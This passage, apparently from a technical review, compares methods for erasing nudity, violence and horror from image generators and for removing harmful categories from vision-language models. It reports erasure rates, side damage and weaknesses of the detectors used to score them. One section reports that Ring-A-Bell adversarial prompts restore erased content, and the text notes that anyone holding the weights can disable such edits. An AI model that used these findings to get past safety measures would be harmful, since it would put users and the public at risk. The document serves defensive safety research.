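| Blood | 39 | 6 | 22 | 17 | 56 |

Erasing "weapons" removed all the weapons but none of the fights. Erasing "violence" removed at least 70% of the pictures for every keyword except "blood", and it removed more fights than erasing "fight" did. The short list of keywords to erase for violence is therefore "violence" and "blood". For nudity, erasing "nudity" alone was enough.

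Erasing a theme's name removed a smaller share of its pictures when the theme was vaguer. Averaged over the prompts in each theme, erasing "nudity" removed 85% of the pictures, erasing "violence" 74% and erasing "horror" 57%. Erasing "horror" removed only 5% of the pictures for "human flesh", so the short list for horror contains both terms. By the same average, erasing the concrete phrase "human flesh" removed 65% of the horror pictures, more than erasing "horror" did, although Chen, Chen and colleagues rank "horror" as the broader term. These samples are small, since every percentage in the test fits a count of 20 pictures or fewer.

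Erasing "vehicle" left cars almost untouched, whereas erasing "violence" removed most fights and corpses. The difference in method may explain much of this. The "vehicle" edits changed how the model responds to that word, while the negative prompt used for "violence" steers the whole image away from the concept, whatever words the user typed.

### Violence, nudity and horror compared

The table gives the erasure proportion on I2P for the nine methods that need only words. Each method targeted one theme at a time.

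| Method | Nudity, 1 word | Nudity, 4 words | Violence, 2 words | Violence, 5 words | Horror, 2 words | Horror, 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 82 | 83 | 87 | 95 | 67 | 74 |
| SLD, medium | 68 | 67 | 84 | 88 | 61 | 68 |
| SLD, strong | 89 | 91 | 92 | 97 | 75 | 83 |
| SLD, maximum | 94 | 97 | 95 | 99 | 82 | 90 |
| ESD-u | 72 | 64 | 15 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| ESD-x | 48 | 42 | 35 | 40 | 17 | 17 |
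| SPM | 6 | 8 | 12 | 19 | 7 | 10 |
| UCE | 49 | 65 | 41 | 65 | 11 | 5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 82 | 72 | 78 | 94 | 44 | 45 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 60 | 68 | 41 | 44 |

Violence was easier to erase than nudity for all four steering methods but much harder for ESD-u. With the full lists, horror was harder to erase than violence for all nine methods, and it had the lowest average on each of the other three prompt collections. Chen, Chen and colleagues explain that nudity and violence usually involve something definite, such as body parts or blood, while horror often comes from mood, atmosphere and symbols.

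Listing more parts helped only when the method could already remove those parts. For violence, the longer keyword list closed the gap, mainly because UCE and AdvUnlearn improved by 25 and 16 points. For horror, it improved each steering method by another seven or eight points, but the five methods that change weights did not improve on average.

Training on example pictures did not solve the problem either. SalUn, trained on 1,000 pictures, removed 97% of nudity and 95% of violence but only 46% of horror. The best method that changes the weights removed 53% of horror. After MACE erased horror, the detector found about 15% more horror pictures than before, possibly because one of the things it looks for is "distorted face", so an edit that damages the model's ability to draw faces could raise the count.

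The methods that did best on horror therefore leave the model able to generate horror images, and anyone who has the weights can turn the methods off, just as they could turn off a filter.

### One edit or three

Chen, Chen and colleagues also gave each method all 14 keywords at once, or pictures made from them, and counted the pictures that still showed any of the themes. ESD-u had removed 64% of nudity when that was its only target, but only 6% of unsafe pictures on I2P when it targeted all 14 keywords.

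Averaging each method's three separate results, weighted by how often the themes appear in I2P, gives a rough comparison. The results use the full keyword lists and, for the methods that need pictures, 200 pictures per theme. Separate edits do better for nine of the 13 methods. With them, ESD-u reaches 26% instead of 6%, UCE 38% instead of 23%, and the negative prompt 82% instead of 74%. AdvUnlearn does worse, at 65% instead of 71%.

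This supports splitting, with two reservations. The combined test is stricter, because a picture that was both violent and frightening counts as a failure until both themes are gone. Also, Chen, Chen and colleagues made the separate edits in separate models and did not merge them, and merging could lose some of the advantage.

They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which its developers retrained after using a classifier to filter unsafe images out of the data. This resembles the retraining used as the standard in the strict definition of unlearning. The model produced only 4% less nudity and 3% less violence than version 1.4, and slightly more horror. The two versions also use different text encoders, so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect. Still, retraining on filtered data removes a category only to the extent that the filter detects it.

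### What the edits damaged

To measure how much the edits damaged ordinary image generation, Chen, Chen and colleagues used the edited models to generate images from 10,000 ordinary captions. They scored the images with FID, which compares them as a group with real photographs (lower is better), and with a CLIP score, which measures how well each image matches its caption (higher is better).

Chen, Chen and colleagues found that SalUn did more damage when given more example pictures, especially for horror. With 20 pictures, FID was about 19 for both violence and horror. With 1,000, it was 25.5 for violence and 46.6 for horror, although the horror edit had removed less than half as much of its target as the violence edit had.

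Longer keyword lists could also lower the CLIP score. With AdvUnlearn, going from two horror keywords to five lowered the score from 23.6 to 20.8 and removed less than one percentage point more horror. For violence, the longer list removed 16 percentage points more and lowered the score by only 0.3, though it was already down to 20.9 with the shorter list.

Erasing nudity can also erase feet, armpits and bellies, because they often appear in the same pictures as the parts a developer wants to hide. Medium SLD reduced exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks by 12 points more than other body parts, while SalUn reduced the other body parts by six points more. The researchers suggest that training on unsafe pictures had led SalUn to associate the whole human body with nudity.

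### Prompts designed to break the edit

Nudity is no longer much easier to erase than horror when prompts are designed to bring the erased concept back. Chen, Chen and colleagues used Ring-A-Bell, a tool that searches for such prompts, to produce 501 of them across the three themes. On average, the 13 methods removed 41% of nudity, 52% of violence and 38% of horror from the resulting pictures. The negative prompt removed only 6% of nudity on these prompts, compared with 83% on I2P.

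Against the attack, AdvUnlearn still removed 92% of nudity, nearly all the violence and 84% of horror, compared with only 45% of horror on I2P. The attack starts from the meaning of the keywords, so its prompts may be closer than users' prompts to what AdvUnlearn trained on. A high score against an attack therefore doesn't guarantee that an edit covers the ordinary cases of a vague category.

### How far to trust the detectors

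Chen, Chen and colleagues used VQA, a model that answers questions about images, rather than a person to decide which pictures were unsafe after an edit. They asked it whether each picture showed the keywords in the full list and counted the picture as unsafe if the probability of "yes" was above 50%. The removal and the test therefore rely on the same keywords. Both could miss a frightening picture that fits none of the five horror keywords, although "disturbing" is broad enough to cover many such pictures.

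When checked against the annotators' labels, several detectors varied widely in reliability from theme to theme. CLIP found only 35% of the violent pictures, yet it classified about 91% of all pictures correctly for violence because most contained none. MHSC, a classifier built for unsafe images, found 16% of the horror pictures. If a study counted only the horror that MHSC found after an edit, even a useless edit would look successful. Comparing the counts before and after the edit avoids this only if the detector misses the same share both times.

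VQA has the opposite weakness. It found 95% of the horror pictures, but its published scores imply that about a quarter of the pictures it flagged as horror were false alarms. If it flagged 100 pictures, 75 of them correctly, an edit that removed those 75 and left the others unchanged would score 75% instead of 100%. False alarms can therefore make horror look harder to erase than it is, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if no false alarms disappeared, the average of 44% would correspond to a true rate of about 58%, still below the 68% measured for violence.

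Detectors can give very different results even for nudity. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked the same pictures from the image generator FLUX with NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts, and LlavaGuard, which rates a whole picture against a safety policy. On one set of attack prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the unedited model's pictures and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5%. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, the TEA edit lowered NudeNet's rate from 72.2% to 48.1%, a drop of about a third, and LlavaGuard's from 46.8% to 16.5%, a drop of about two thirds. Some of the pictures that NudeNet still flagged showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs.

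### A word list written by a language model

Instead of collecting keywords by hand, a developer can ask a language model for them. Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) do this in *CE-SDWV*, and they use the words to find directions to delete rather than as separate targets. The method works on the tokens of the prompt and leaves the image generator's weights unchanged:

1. GPT-4 lists words for the concept, such as "unclothed" and "undressed", adds synonyms and writes sentences that use them about a man or a woman.
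2. The text encoder, which turns a prompt into vectors, processes the sentences. The developer keeps the vectors for the listed words and for the end of each sentence, and finds the few directions that account for most of what these vectors share.
3. For every token in a user's prompt, the method deletes those directions by projection, the operation that Shah and colleagues used on harm directions.

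It treats every token because the encoder spreads each word's meaning across the prompt's tokens. When Tu, Feng and colleagues encoded a prompt containing "naked" and then removed that word's vector, the vectors for "smile" and for the end of the text still carried enough information for Stable Diffusion to draw a nude. A final step, late in the drawing process, adjusts the tokens to restore detail without moving them back along the deleted directions.

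On I2P, NudeNet found 743 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures and 84 after the edit. More than half of the 84 were bellies, and exposed female breasts fell from 266 to 13. Detections fell as more directions were deleted, from 314 with one to 84 with five and 62 with nine.

Using more text to find its directions hardly affected how much CE-SDWV removed. It left 93 detections with 50 token vectors and 87 with 4,000. But FID improved from 15.9 to 13.8, so more examples reduced the side damage. AdvUnlearn's longer horror list increased it, probably because AdvUnlearn has to suppress each extra keyword, while CE-SDWV uses extra examples to find what the words have in common.

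Farashah and colleagues give further evidence that a concept is encoded in more than the words that name it. Their method, TEA, retrains the text encoder until a second network can no longer distinguish prompts about nudity from matching harmless ones. When they trained the encoder only on the words that named the concept, 28.3% of one set of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.2% when they trained it on every word. Most of the training prompts described women, but the edit removed male nudity about as well as female nudity, so it generalised beyond the cases listed in training.

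These papers don't test either method on violence or horror. CE-SDWV depends on the words sharing a few strong directions, which seems plausible for synonyms of "naked" but less certain for horror, because "horror" and "human flesh" behaved very differently as negative prompts. Tu, Feng and colleagues leave erasing several concepts at once to future work.

### Violence and hate in newer work

*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) suggests that violence has several visual forms, and distinguishes bloodshed, gunfights and riots. These are more natural components than a list of words because each is a kind of scene.

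*PEAK* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for violence inside the image generator, and selects features that respond to blood and injured body parts. Suppressing these features changes the violent pictures in the paper's examples. However, a riot or an armed threat need not involve blood, so these features may cover bloodshed but miss other forms of violence.

Evaluations have also begun to include hate. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a vision-language model separate written instructions for judging eight categories, including hate, harassment and self-harm. The model grades each picture as not relevant, safe, partial or full, which leaves room for doubtful cases that a yes-or-no detector would have to put in one class. But it judges only the picture. If a prompt about discrimination produces an ordinary portrait,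 the model has nothing hateful to grade, and the hateful meaning may return when someone adds a caption.

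## Abstract and concrete concepts in vision-language models

Three themes (nudity, violence and horror) are too few to show whether abstraction itself makes a concept hard to remove. Two experiments used many more concepts with vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. *SAUCE* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods of removing 30 concrete and 30 abstract concepts, and every method did worse on the abstract ones. *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (Jin, Han and Kim, 2026) described each unwanted category with 5, 10, 15 or 20 smaller concepts. Using more concepts helped a little, but the experiment didn't test whether a longer list catches harms that aren't on it.

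### Splitting activations into features

A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers (activations), and a language model, which processes them together with the question. SAUCE changes the activations in the next-to-last layer of the vision encoder, without changing the weights of either part.

To find what to change, it uses a sparse autoencoder, the tool that language-model researchers use to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features. For a list of activations x, the autoencoder computes

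z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The matrices W and the constants b come from training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z contains one number per feature, which measures how active that feature is. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ adds up the directions of the active features. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ zᵢ

The second term is the penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given picture. In the open model LLaVA-v1.5-7B, x has 1,024 numbers and z has 65,536. Li, Geng and colleagues trained the autoencoder on about 1.28 million pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 object classes. Training used no class labels, but one feature came to respond to trains, another to violins and another to toilets.

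The next step is to find the features that belong to the target. For each feature, the developer computes

score = (its share of all activity on pictures with the concept) − (its share on pictures without it)

Suppose one feature accounts for 15% of the activity on pictures of birds and 1% on other pictures. Its score for "bird" is the difference, 0.14. A feature for leaves that accounts for 10% and 9% scores 0.01. SAUCE selects the features with the highest scores.

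While the model runs, SAUCE multiplies the selected features by −0.5 and passes the rebuilt activations to the next layer. If the bird feature's activation is 4, it becomes −2. The negative value pushes the activations in the direction opposite to the feature, while setting it to zero would only remove the feature's contribution. Both the score and the negative scaling follow *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), which used them to erase concepts from an image generator.

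### Sixty concepts in two models

Li, Geng and colleagues removed concrete and abstract concepts from LLaVA and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. The concrete concepts were 20 objects, such as "cat", "cannon" and "envelope", and 10 sports, and the abstract ones were 10 colours, 10 emotions and 10 materials. For each concept, they used 200 pictures for removal and 50 for testing.

They compared SAUCE with four methods that retrain the model. Gradient ascent uses only the training loss with its sign reversed. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on a retain set, and KL minimisation adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that set. Both use other concepts from the same domain as the retain set. Preference optimisation trains the model to refuse questions about the target.

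The table gives the share of picture descriptions that no longer mentioned the target, as judged by GPT-4o:

| Method | LLaVA, concrete, % | LLaVA, abstract, % | Drop, points | Llama, concrete, % | Llama, abstract, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAUCE | 86.3 | 83.1 | 3.2 | 93.8 | 86.3 | 7.5 |
| Preference optimisation | 74.6 | 61.3 | 13.3 | 78.0 | 62.5 | 15.5 |
| KL minimisation | 70.5 | 59.4 | 11.1 | 73.4 | 63.8 | 9.6 |
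| Gradient difference | 65.3 | 52.7 | 12.6 | 65.2 | 50.1 | 15.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 59.1 | 49.3 | 9.8 | 60.1 | 47.0 | 13.1 |

When the researchers asked directly whether a picture contained the concept, all five methods again did worse on abstract concepts in both models, by between 3.6 and 16.2 points. The choice of method still mattered more than the kind of concept, since SAUCE removed more of the abstract concepts than any other method removed of the concrete ones.

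These scores count any description without the target as a success, including a refusal or nonsense. On LLaVA's abstract concepts, for example, gradient ascent lost the target in 49.3% of cases, but it also lost 48.1% of the other concepts in the same domain, so it was hardly selective. Li, Geng and colleagues also give no score for the unedited models. If LLaVA often fails to mention that a person looks relaxed, some of the omissions counted as successes would have happened without the edit. Such omissions are probably more common with emotions and materials than with objects, in which case the true drop is larger than the table suggests.

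### Why abstract concepts did worse

Li, Geng and colleagues speculate that the features of concrete concepts are more independent and localised, which makes these concepts easier to isolate. They don't test this. One test would be to count how many features respond to each concept.

SAUCE's figures for side damage fit the conjecture that the features for "blue" are also used for other concepts. When SAUCE removed a concrete concept from LLaVA, the model kept 90.6% of the other concepts in the same domain and 93.7% of those in other domains. When it removed an abstract concept, the figures were 82.7% and 83.4%. Llama's figures were 8.5 and 7 points lower for abstract concepts than for concrete ones. SAUCE's side damage worsened more than its removal did when the concept was abstract.

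The autoencoder's training data could also have favoured objects. It came from ImageNet, a collection of object photographs. The pictures for the object tests came from ImageNet too, while those for every other domain came from a Google image search. The choice of training pictures may explain part of SAUCE's small drop, but it can't explain why abstract concepts were harder for all five methods, because the other four use no autoencoder and dropped further than SAUCE did.

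The test pictures are another possible cause. A photograph found by searching for "red" often has some blue in it, and most rooms contain wood, metal, glass and fabric. The forget and retain sets for a colour or a material therefore overlap more than those for cats and boats, which makes the target harder to single out regardless of the model's features. Separate scores for each domain would help test this explanation, because photographs of different emotions should overlap less than photographs of different colours, but the published results combine all three abstract domains.

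### Do colours and emotions stand in for harm?

Li, Geng and colleagues call a concept abstract when it has a weaker physical manifestation and depends more on context. *Language with Vision* (2022) explains that psychologists who study words use a different standard, based on people's ratings of how far a word refers to something perceptible. Sensory properties such as shape and colour make "pancake" a concrete word. By that standard, red and leather are also concrete. Of the 30 abstract concepts, only the 10 emotions resemble horror or hate, because a viewer has to infer them from signs.

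The experiment is therefore weak evidence about concepts that lack a clear physical form, and almost none about broad or disputed categories. Its result is consistent with those for image generators, where horror was harder to erase than violence, but it isn't a reliable guide to how large the drop would be for harm categories.

Another problem is that the model may replace a removed concept with a similar one, as it did in the published examples. After SAUCE removed "bird", LLaVA described a bird as a cat. In other examples, it described a wooden boat as plastic and a volleyball player as standing on a tennis court. These substitutions are harmless, but concepts similar to one component of a harm category are often components of the same category. A model that calls a rifle a pistol no longer recognises the rifle but still describes a weapon. Removing all the components together might avoid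 this, and Li, Geng and colleagues found that SAUCE could remove several concepts at once without losing effectiveness. For abstract concepts, the loss in retained abilities stayed within 5%.

### Looking for a graded scale

Comparing only two groups of concepts can't show how removal changes as concepts become gradually more abstract. No published study seems to measure removal along a scale of abstractness, though several come close.

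Some evidence from image generators counts against the conjecture about localised features. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) focus on erasing objects because they consider it considerably harder than erasing artistic styles. If localised features made concepts easier to erase, styles should be harder, because a style such as Impressionism has no shape and covers the whole picture. However, their generator had extra training on a fixed set of 50 styles, which may have made those styles unusually easy to separate. In *Erasing with Precision* (2025), most methods could erase concepts with proper names, including art styles and characters, but sometimes struggled with "cat" and "dog". Cats and dogs are concrete but less specific than named characters, so this result favours narrow components over broad ones. Lu and colleagues compared ways of erasing ten objects and three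 styles, but left abstract ideas such as "violence" for others to study.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a graded test. It covers 150 properties that a language model's answer might have, 50 at each of three levels. The lowest level covers surface form, such as emojis or capital letters. The middle level covers what the answer does, such as asking a clarifying question, and the highest covers persona and topic. The researchers added a direction for each property to the hidden states of three small models and had another model judge whether the answer showed the property and still made sense.

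The surface properties were the hardest to produce. With the simpler of two methods for finding a direction, the success rates in Gemma-2-2B were 12.2% for surface properties (the lowest level), 29.7% for the middle level and 27.0% for the highest. These rates are low because they average over many steering strengths, including some that were much too weak or too strong. The order was the same for all three models and both methods. If concreteness made a concept easier to control, surface properties should have had the highest success rate. But the experiment added properties rather than removing them, and the two can differ, as Joad and colleagues found with refusal.

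In *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) edited older language models to accept false statements, some specific ("a British Shorthair is a kind of dog") and some general ("a cat is a kind of plant"). They conclude that general facts are harder to change, but the difference was statistically significant in only 3 of their 12 combinations of model and method, and in none with GPT-J, the largest model. If the tests were one-sided, as they describe, the p-values above 0.95 in five of the other nine combinations would mean that general facts were easier to change.

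Results from two other editing papers are similarly mixed. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that some methods changed the definitions of the narrowest concepts more often than those of broader ones, but describes the gap as minor. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found that one popular method did worse at editing definitions of concepts than individual facts, and that the model deteriorated faster when definitions were edited.

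A fairly easy direct test would be to take words that people have already rated for concreteness, remove each one with the same method, and plot the removal rate against the rating. Repeating the experiment with specificity would show which of the two affects removal. The distinction matters because splitting a category reliably produces more specific concepts, but not always more concrete ones.

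### Finding a concept and removing it

A sparse autoencoder can detect a concept well but still remove it badly. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders for image generators, using negative scaling or a similar subtraction to erase objects. At typical strengths, 19% to 84% of the activation values after the edit fell outside the generator's normal range. A vision-language model found visible faults in 43% to 61% of the edited pictures, compared with 1% or 2% of unedited ones. In one set of pictures from the edited SAEmnesia model, the vision-language model found faults in 39.5%, while a majority of human annotators found them in 90.7%.

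The usual scores don't reflect this damage, because a ruined picture in which a classifier can't detect a horse counts as a successful erasure. Cassano and colleagues therefore used the autoencoder only to locate the object. Wherever its features detected a horse, they replaced that patch of activations with one from elsewhere in the same picture. Faults fell to between 8% and 22.5%. With the SAEmnesia autoencoder, the share of erased objects that the classifier failed to recognise fell from 94.7% to 91.4%, but recognition of the pictures' styles rose from 88.5% to 98.0%.

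SAUCE may have the same problem. Its output is text, so there are no visible faults to count, and Li, Geng and colleagues don't report whether the scaled activations stay in their normal range. An experiment on language models adds to the concern. O'Brien and colleagues, cited by Cassano and colleagues, found that changing features to control refusals lowered scores on unrelated tests, whichever features they changed.

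The features may also not match the concepts that a developer wants to remove. General features can have gaps because of the absorption described earlier, and a single concept can be spread over many features. *SAEmnesia* addresses the second problem with labels. During training, an extra loss term trains one chosen feature to respond whenever its concept appears in the prompt, so the developer later has to scale only that feature. This raised object removal from SAeUron's 87.2% to 94.7% and preserved other objects better. But a concept gets its own feature only if somebody listed it before training, which brings back the problem of the remainder.

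Even when an autoencoder works well, anyone who has the weights can leave it out, as with a filter.

### Describing a category by its concepts

Jin and colleagues also separate detection from response. Their method, CORE, uses a set of small concepts to detect a forbidden request, then steers the model towards a refusal. They designed it for deletion requests that arrive one after another, as would happen if a developer kept finding new kinds of harm.

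Each forget category is a type of picture combined with a type of question, such as a photograph of grenades and a request for instructions to make them. CORE handles a new category in five steps:

1. List the concepts. ChatGPT receives one example of the category and writes 20 short descriptions of what the picture shows and 20 of what the question asks for. For grenades, they include "Metal shells, safety pins visible" and "Guide to harmful object assembly".
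2. Detect them. Small networks, called concept modules, learn to score how well each description fits a picture or a question. Their training targets are similarity scores from existing models that compare pictures or sentences with text.
3. Weight them. With many categories on the list, unrelated concepts often get high scores too. A further network, the modulator, learns to tell from all the scores which category the input belongs to, and reduces the scores of concepts from other categories.
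4. Refuse. The model has 20 "refusers", which are altered copies of the part that passes visual information to the language model. A router picks two of them according to the concept scores and adds their output to the visual information, and the language model responds with a refusal. Similar categories share refusers, while a category unlike the earlier ones gets others that have seen little use.
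5. Calibrate. The refusers' output is multiplied by a number β between 0 and 1, which is larger the more the input resembles something on the list.

The last step is essential because the refusers alone refuse almost everything. Without that step, the model answered only 7.7% of harmless queries, compared with 92.9% for the full method.

Jin and colleagues made 16 requests in a row. Twelve came from a safety benchmark that divides six types of harm, including weapons, violence and hate speech, into ten categories each. The other four asked the model to stop naming 80 kinds of everyday object or animal. They measured the results in several ways:

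- The context-aware refusal rate (CRR) is the share of forbidden queries that receive a refusal suited to their category. A refusal to classify a photograph doesn't count if the user asked how to build a weapon.
- The refusal gap is the share of forbidden queries that receive some other refusal. Adding it to the CRR gives the share that the model refuses in any form.
- The answer rate is the share of harmless queries that the model doesn't refuse.
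- Specificity is the model's average score on three general benchmarks, as a percentage of the original model's score.
- Response similarity averages three measures of how closely the answers match those of the original model. It should be high for harmless queries and low for forbidden ones.

In the main experiment, with the language model Vicuna-7B, CORE ended with a CRR of 90.7% and an answer rate of 88.0%. The best of seven other methods reached 73.0% and 81.8%. By the end, another of the seven answered only 8.8% of harmless queries, a loss similar to the near-total one in image generators after a hundred successive erasures.

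### Five concepts or twenty

Jin and colleagues then varied the number of visual and textual concepts per category. The first column of results is an average over all 16 requests, and the next four columns show results measured after the last request.

| Concepts per category | CRR, average, % | CRR, final, % | Any refusal, final, % | Answer rate, final, % | Specificity, final, % | Training per request, minutes |
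|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.1 | 84.5 | 91.3 | 85.8 | 95.2 | 14 |
| 10 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 93.2 | 89.5 | 95.2 | 16 |
| 15 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.4 | 18 |
| 20 | 88.1 | 86.2 | 95.6 | 92.9 | 97.8 | 21 |

The researchers describe performance as stable from 10 concepts upwards. The final CRR fits that description, but the average CRR rose more between 15 and 20 concepts than between 5 and 10. For safety, whether the model refuses also matters more than how well it words the refusal. Going from 5 concepts to 20 roughly halved the share of forbidden queries the model failed to refuse at the end, from 8.7% to 4.4%, while the model answered more harmless queries. Averaged over all the requests, though, the answer rate was slightly higher with 5 concepts (87.9%) than with 20 (86.7%). Response similarity for harmless queries barely changed above 10 concepts.

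The extra concepts cost little. Training took about six minutes longer per request, and peak memory use rose from 35 to 37 gigabytes.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the paper gives a single figure for each setting. The main experiment used the same language model and the same 20 concepts per category, but its final CRR was 4.5 points higher than the one in the table. Whatever differed between the two runs changed the final CRR more than quadrupling the number of concepts did.

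Repetition in the lists helps explain the small effect. Many of the 20 textual concepts for grenades are paraphrases, such as "Steps for producing harmful product" and "Complete guide to dangerous item creation", so adding more of them covers few new cases. Lists written by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also gave similar final CRRs, between 84.9% and 87.0%.

It's also unclear how much of CORE's success comes from breaking categories into concepts. The modulator learns from category labels, and a classifier could learn to predict those labels directly from the picture and the question. Jin and colleagues tested removing the modulator, the routing rule and the calibration one at a time, but they don't report a version that removes only the concepts.

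### Categories that nobody listed

CORE splits harm in two steps. The benchmark divides "weapons" into ten categories, and ChatGPT then describes each category with up to 20 concepts. The experiment varied only the second step, so it shows how finely to describe a listed category. Coverage depends mostly on the first step, because describing grenades in more detail doesn't cover a kind of weapon missing from the ten categories.

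Jin and colleagues report results only for the categories they unlearned, harmless queries and general benchmarks. They split each type of harm into two requests of five categories each, so after the first request about weapons, the model had unlearned five weapon categories but not the other five. Comparing its refusal rates on the other five before and after that request would have shown how much of the remainder disappears along with the listed components, which is r₀ in the accounting formula.

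The figure may be low because the calibration step weakens the refusers whenever an input looks unlike the listed categories, and an unfamiliar kind of weapon may look as unlike them as a harmless picture does. A developer could make β less strict to catch more of these cases, but the model would then refuse more harmless questions.

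## Harm that lies in the combination or the context

Some outputs are harmful even though none of their components is. A picture of a child drinking wine combines a child, drinking and wine, and a developer would want to keep all three concepts. In other cases, a single concept is harmful or useful depending on what the user intends to do with it. In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) had some success removing combinations from an image generator, but only after someone had named the theme to remove. Unlearning methods for language models have done worse at separating harmful from harmless uses of a single concept.

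### Children, drinking and wine

Nie and colleagues want to edit the generator so that it no longer draws the combination but still draws each part. This is difficult because one theme can take many forms, so a model that no longer draws "kids drink wine" may still draw "boys drink beer". The combination also shares meaning with its parts, so an edit that removes the combination tends to damage the model's ability to draw the parts.

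Their method, COGFD, begins with a graph of related phrases. One copy of GPT-4 proposes entries and a second copy checks them. The graph has three kinds of link:

- Equivalence connects "kids drink wine" to phrases that mean the same, such as "children consume wine".
- Inclusion connects it to related cases of the theme, such as "minor imbibes wine".
- Conjunction connects it to its parts, "kid", "drink" and "wine".

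In the published example, the first copy proposed "youth drinks beverage", which would include a teenager drinking milk. The second copy changed it to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". Each new combination can start another round. The method erases the combinations found through equivalence and inclusion and keeps the parts found through conjunction.

The training step compares the edited model with the original. For any prompt, let D(prompt) be the squared difference between the two models' estimates of the noise in the picture, added up over the early steps of drawing. Training minimises

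loss = α × exp(−D(combination)) + (1 − α) × exp(D(part 1) + D(part 2) + …)

The loss falls when the edited model treats the combination differently from the original, and rises when it treats the parts differently. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1, which protects the parts strongly. Before training, every D is zero and the loss is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. If D for the combination rises to 2 and D for each part stays at zero, the loss drops to about 0.91. If the D values for the parts also rise by a total of 0.1, the loss is about 1.01, which is worse than with no edit.

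Only the early steps count because the generator sets the structure of a picture first, including whether a child and a wine glass appear together, and fills in details later.

### What happened to the parts

Nie and colleagues tested the design on combinations of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in sketch style. They used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched their prompts:

| Version | Combination (lower is better) | Parts (higher is better) |
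|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| COGFD | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| COGFD without conjunction | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| COGFD without equivalence | 27.7 | 28.1 |
| COGFD without inclusion | 24.6 | 27.9 |
| COGFD applied to the last quarter of the steps | 31.0 | 30.2 |

Without the conjunction links, the method erased the combination slightly more thoroughly but damaged the parts far more. It erased very little when applied to the last quarter of the drawing steps instead of the first.

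A further test shows how other erasure methods deal with a combination. For 100 pairs of an object and a style, Nie and colleagues trained each method until a classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in pictures of the pair. They then asked for the same object in other styles, and for other objects in the same style:

| Method | Object still recognised in other styles, % | Style still recognised with other objects, % |
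|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| COGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 42.8 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 73.1 |
| CA | 80.9 | 71.8 |
| FMN | 69.4 | 89.7 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 |

SalUn kept the cat but lost much of the sketch style, while FMN did more damage to the cat. In effect, both methods removed the pair by removing one member. Even erasing a single concept can cause this kind of loss. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods often suppress harmless things that tend to appear in the same pictures as the target.

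"Kids drink wine" is a harder case than a cat in sketch style because it has three parts. The loss protects "kid", "drink" and "wine" separately, but not "kid drinks" or "drink wine", so it does not directly protect images of a child with a glass of juice or an adult with a glass of wine. Nie and colleagues give no scores for harmless themes this similar to their harmful ones.

One test measured how far the effect of removing one harmful combination extends to others on the same theme. It covered ten themes, including underage smoking, drink-driving and weapons in schools, with 100 combinations for each. Each method was given one combination from a theme to remove, and people then judged 495 pictures made from the other 99. COGFD left the fewest harmful pictures in all ten themes.

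The comparison favours COGFD because it expanded its one example into a graph, while the other methods worked from the example alone. ChatGPT 4 also wrote the test combinations, so the graph and the test may share many ideas. Two of the themes are Muslims with pork and Muslims with alcohol. Many people would not call such pictures harmful, so someone still has to decide which themes the method should remove.

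### Why a list of combinations gets too long

A set of n concepts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For 100 harmless concepts, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 sets of four. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each triple would need about 449 hours. With 1,000 concepts, still a small vocabulary for an image generator, there are more than 166 million triples.

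Listing only pairs of concepts doesn't help much. "Child" and "wine" can both appear in a picture of a family dinner, which shows underage drinking only if the child drinks. A list of triples would catch that, but it would leave out how the parts relate. For example, a picture can contain a child and a gun whether a police officer is taking the gun from the child or the child is pointing it at somebody.

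The developer can't simply delete a single concept either. Each of the 100 concepts belongs to 4,851 triples. If ten of the triples that contain "wine" are harmful, erasing "wine" to stop them also affects 4,841 harmless ones.

COGFD starts from a theme and searches for ways to express it, which avoids listing every combination. The work therefore grows with the number of themes, not combinations, but COGFD misses the themes that nobody thought to name.

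### A harmless picture with a harmless caption

The parts can also come from different places, as in a meme, where a short text is printed over a picture. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known demonstration, which pairs the sentence "love the way you smell today" with a photograph of a skunk. The sentence is friendly by itself and the photograph is harmless, but together they make an insult. The meme is no longer insulting if the skunk is replaced with roses, or if the text is changed to a plain remark about how skunks smell.

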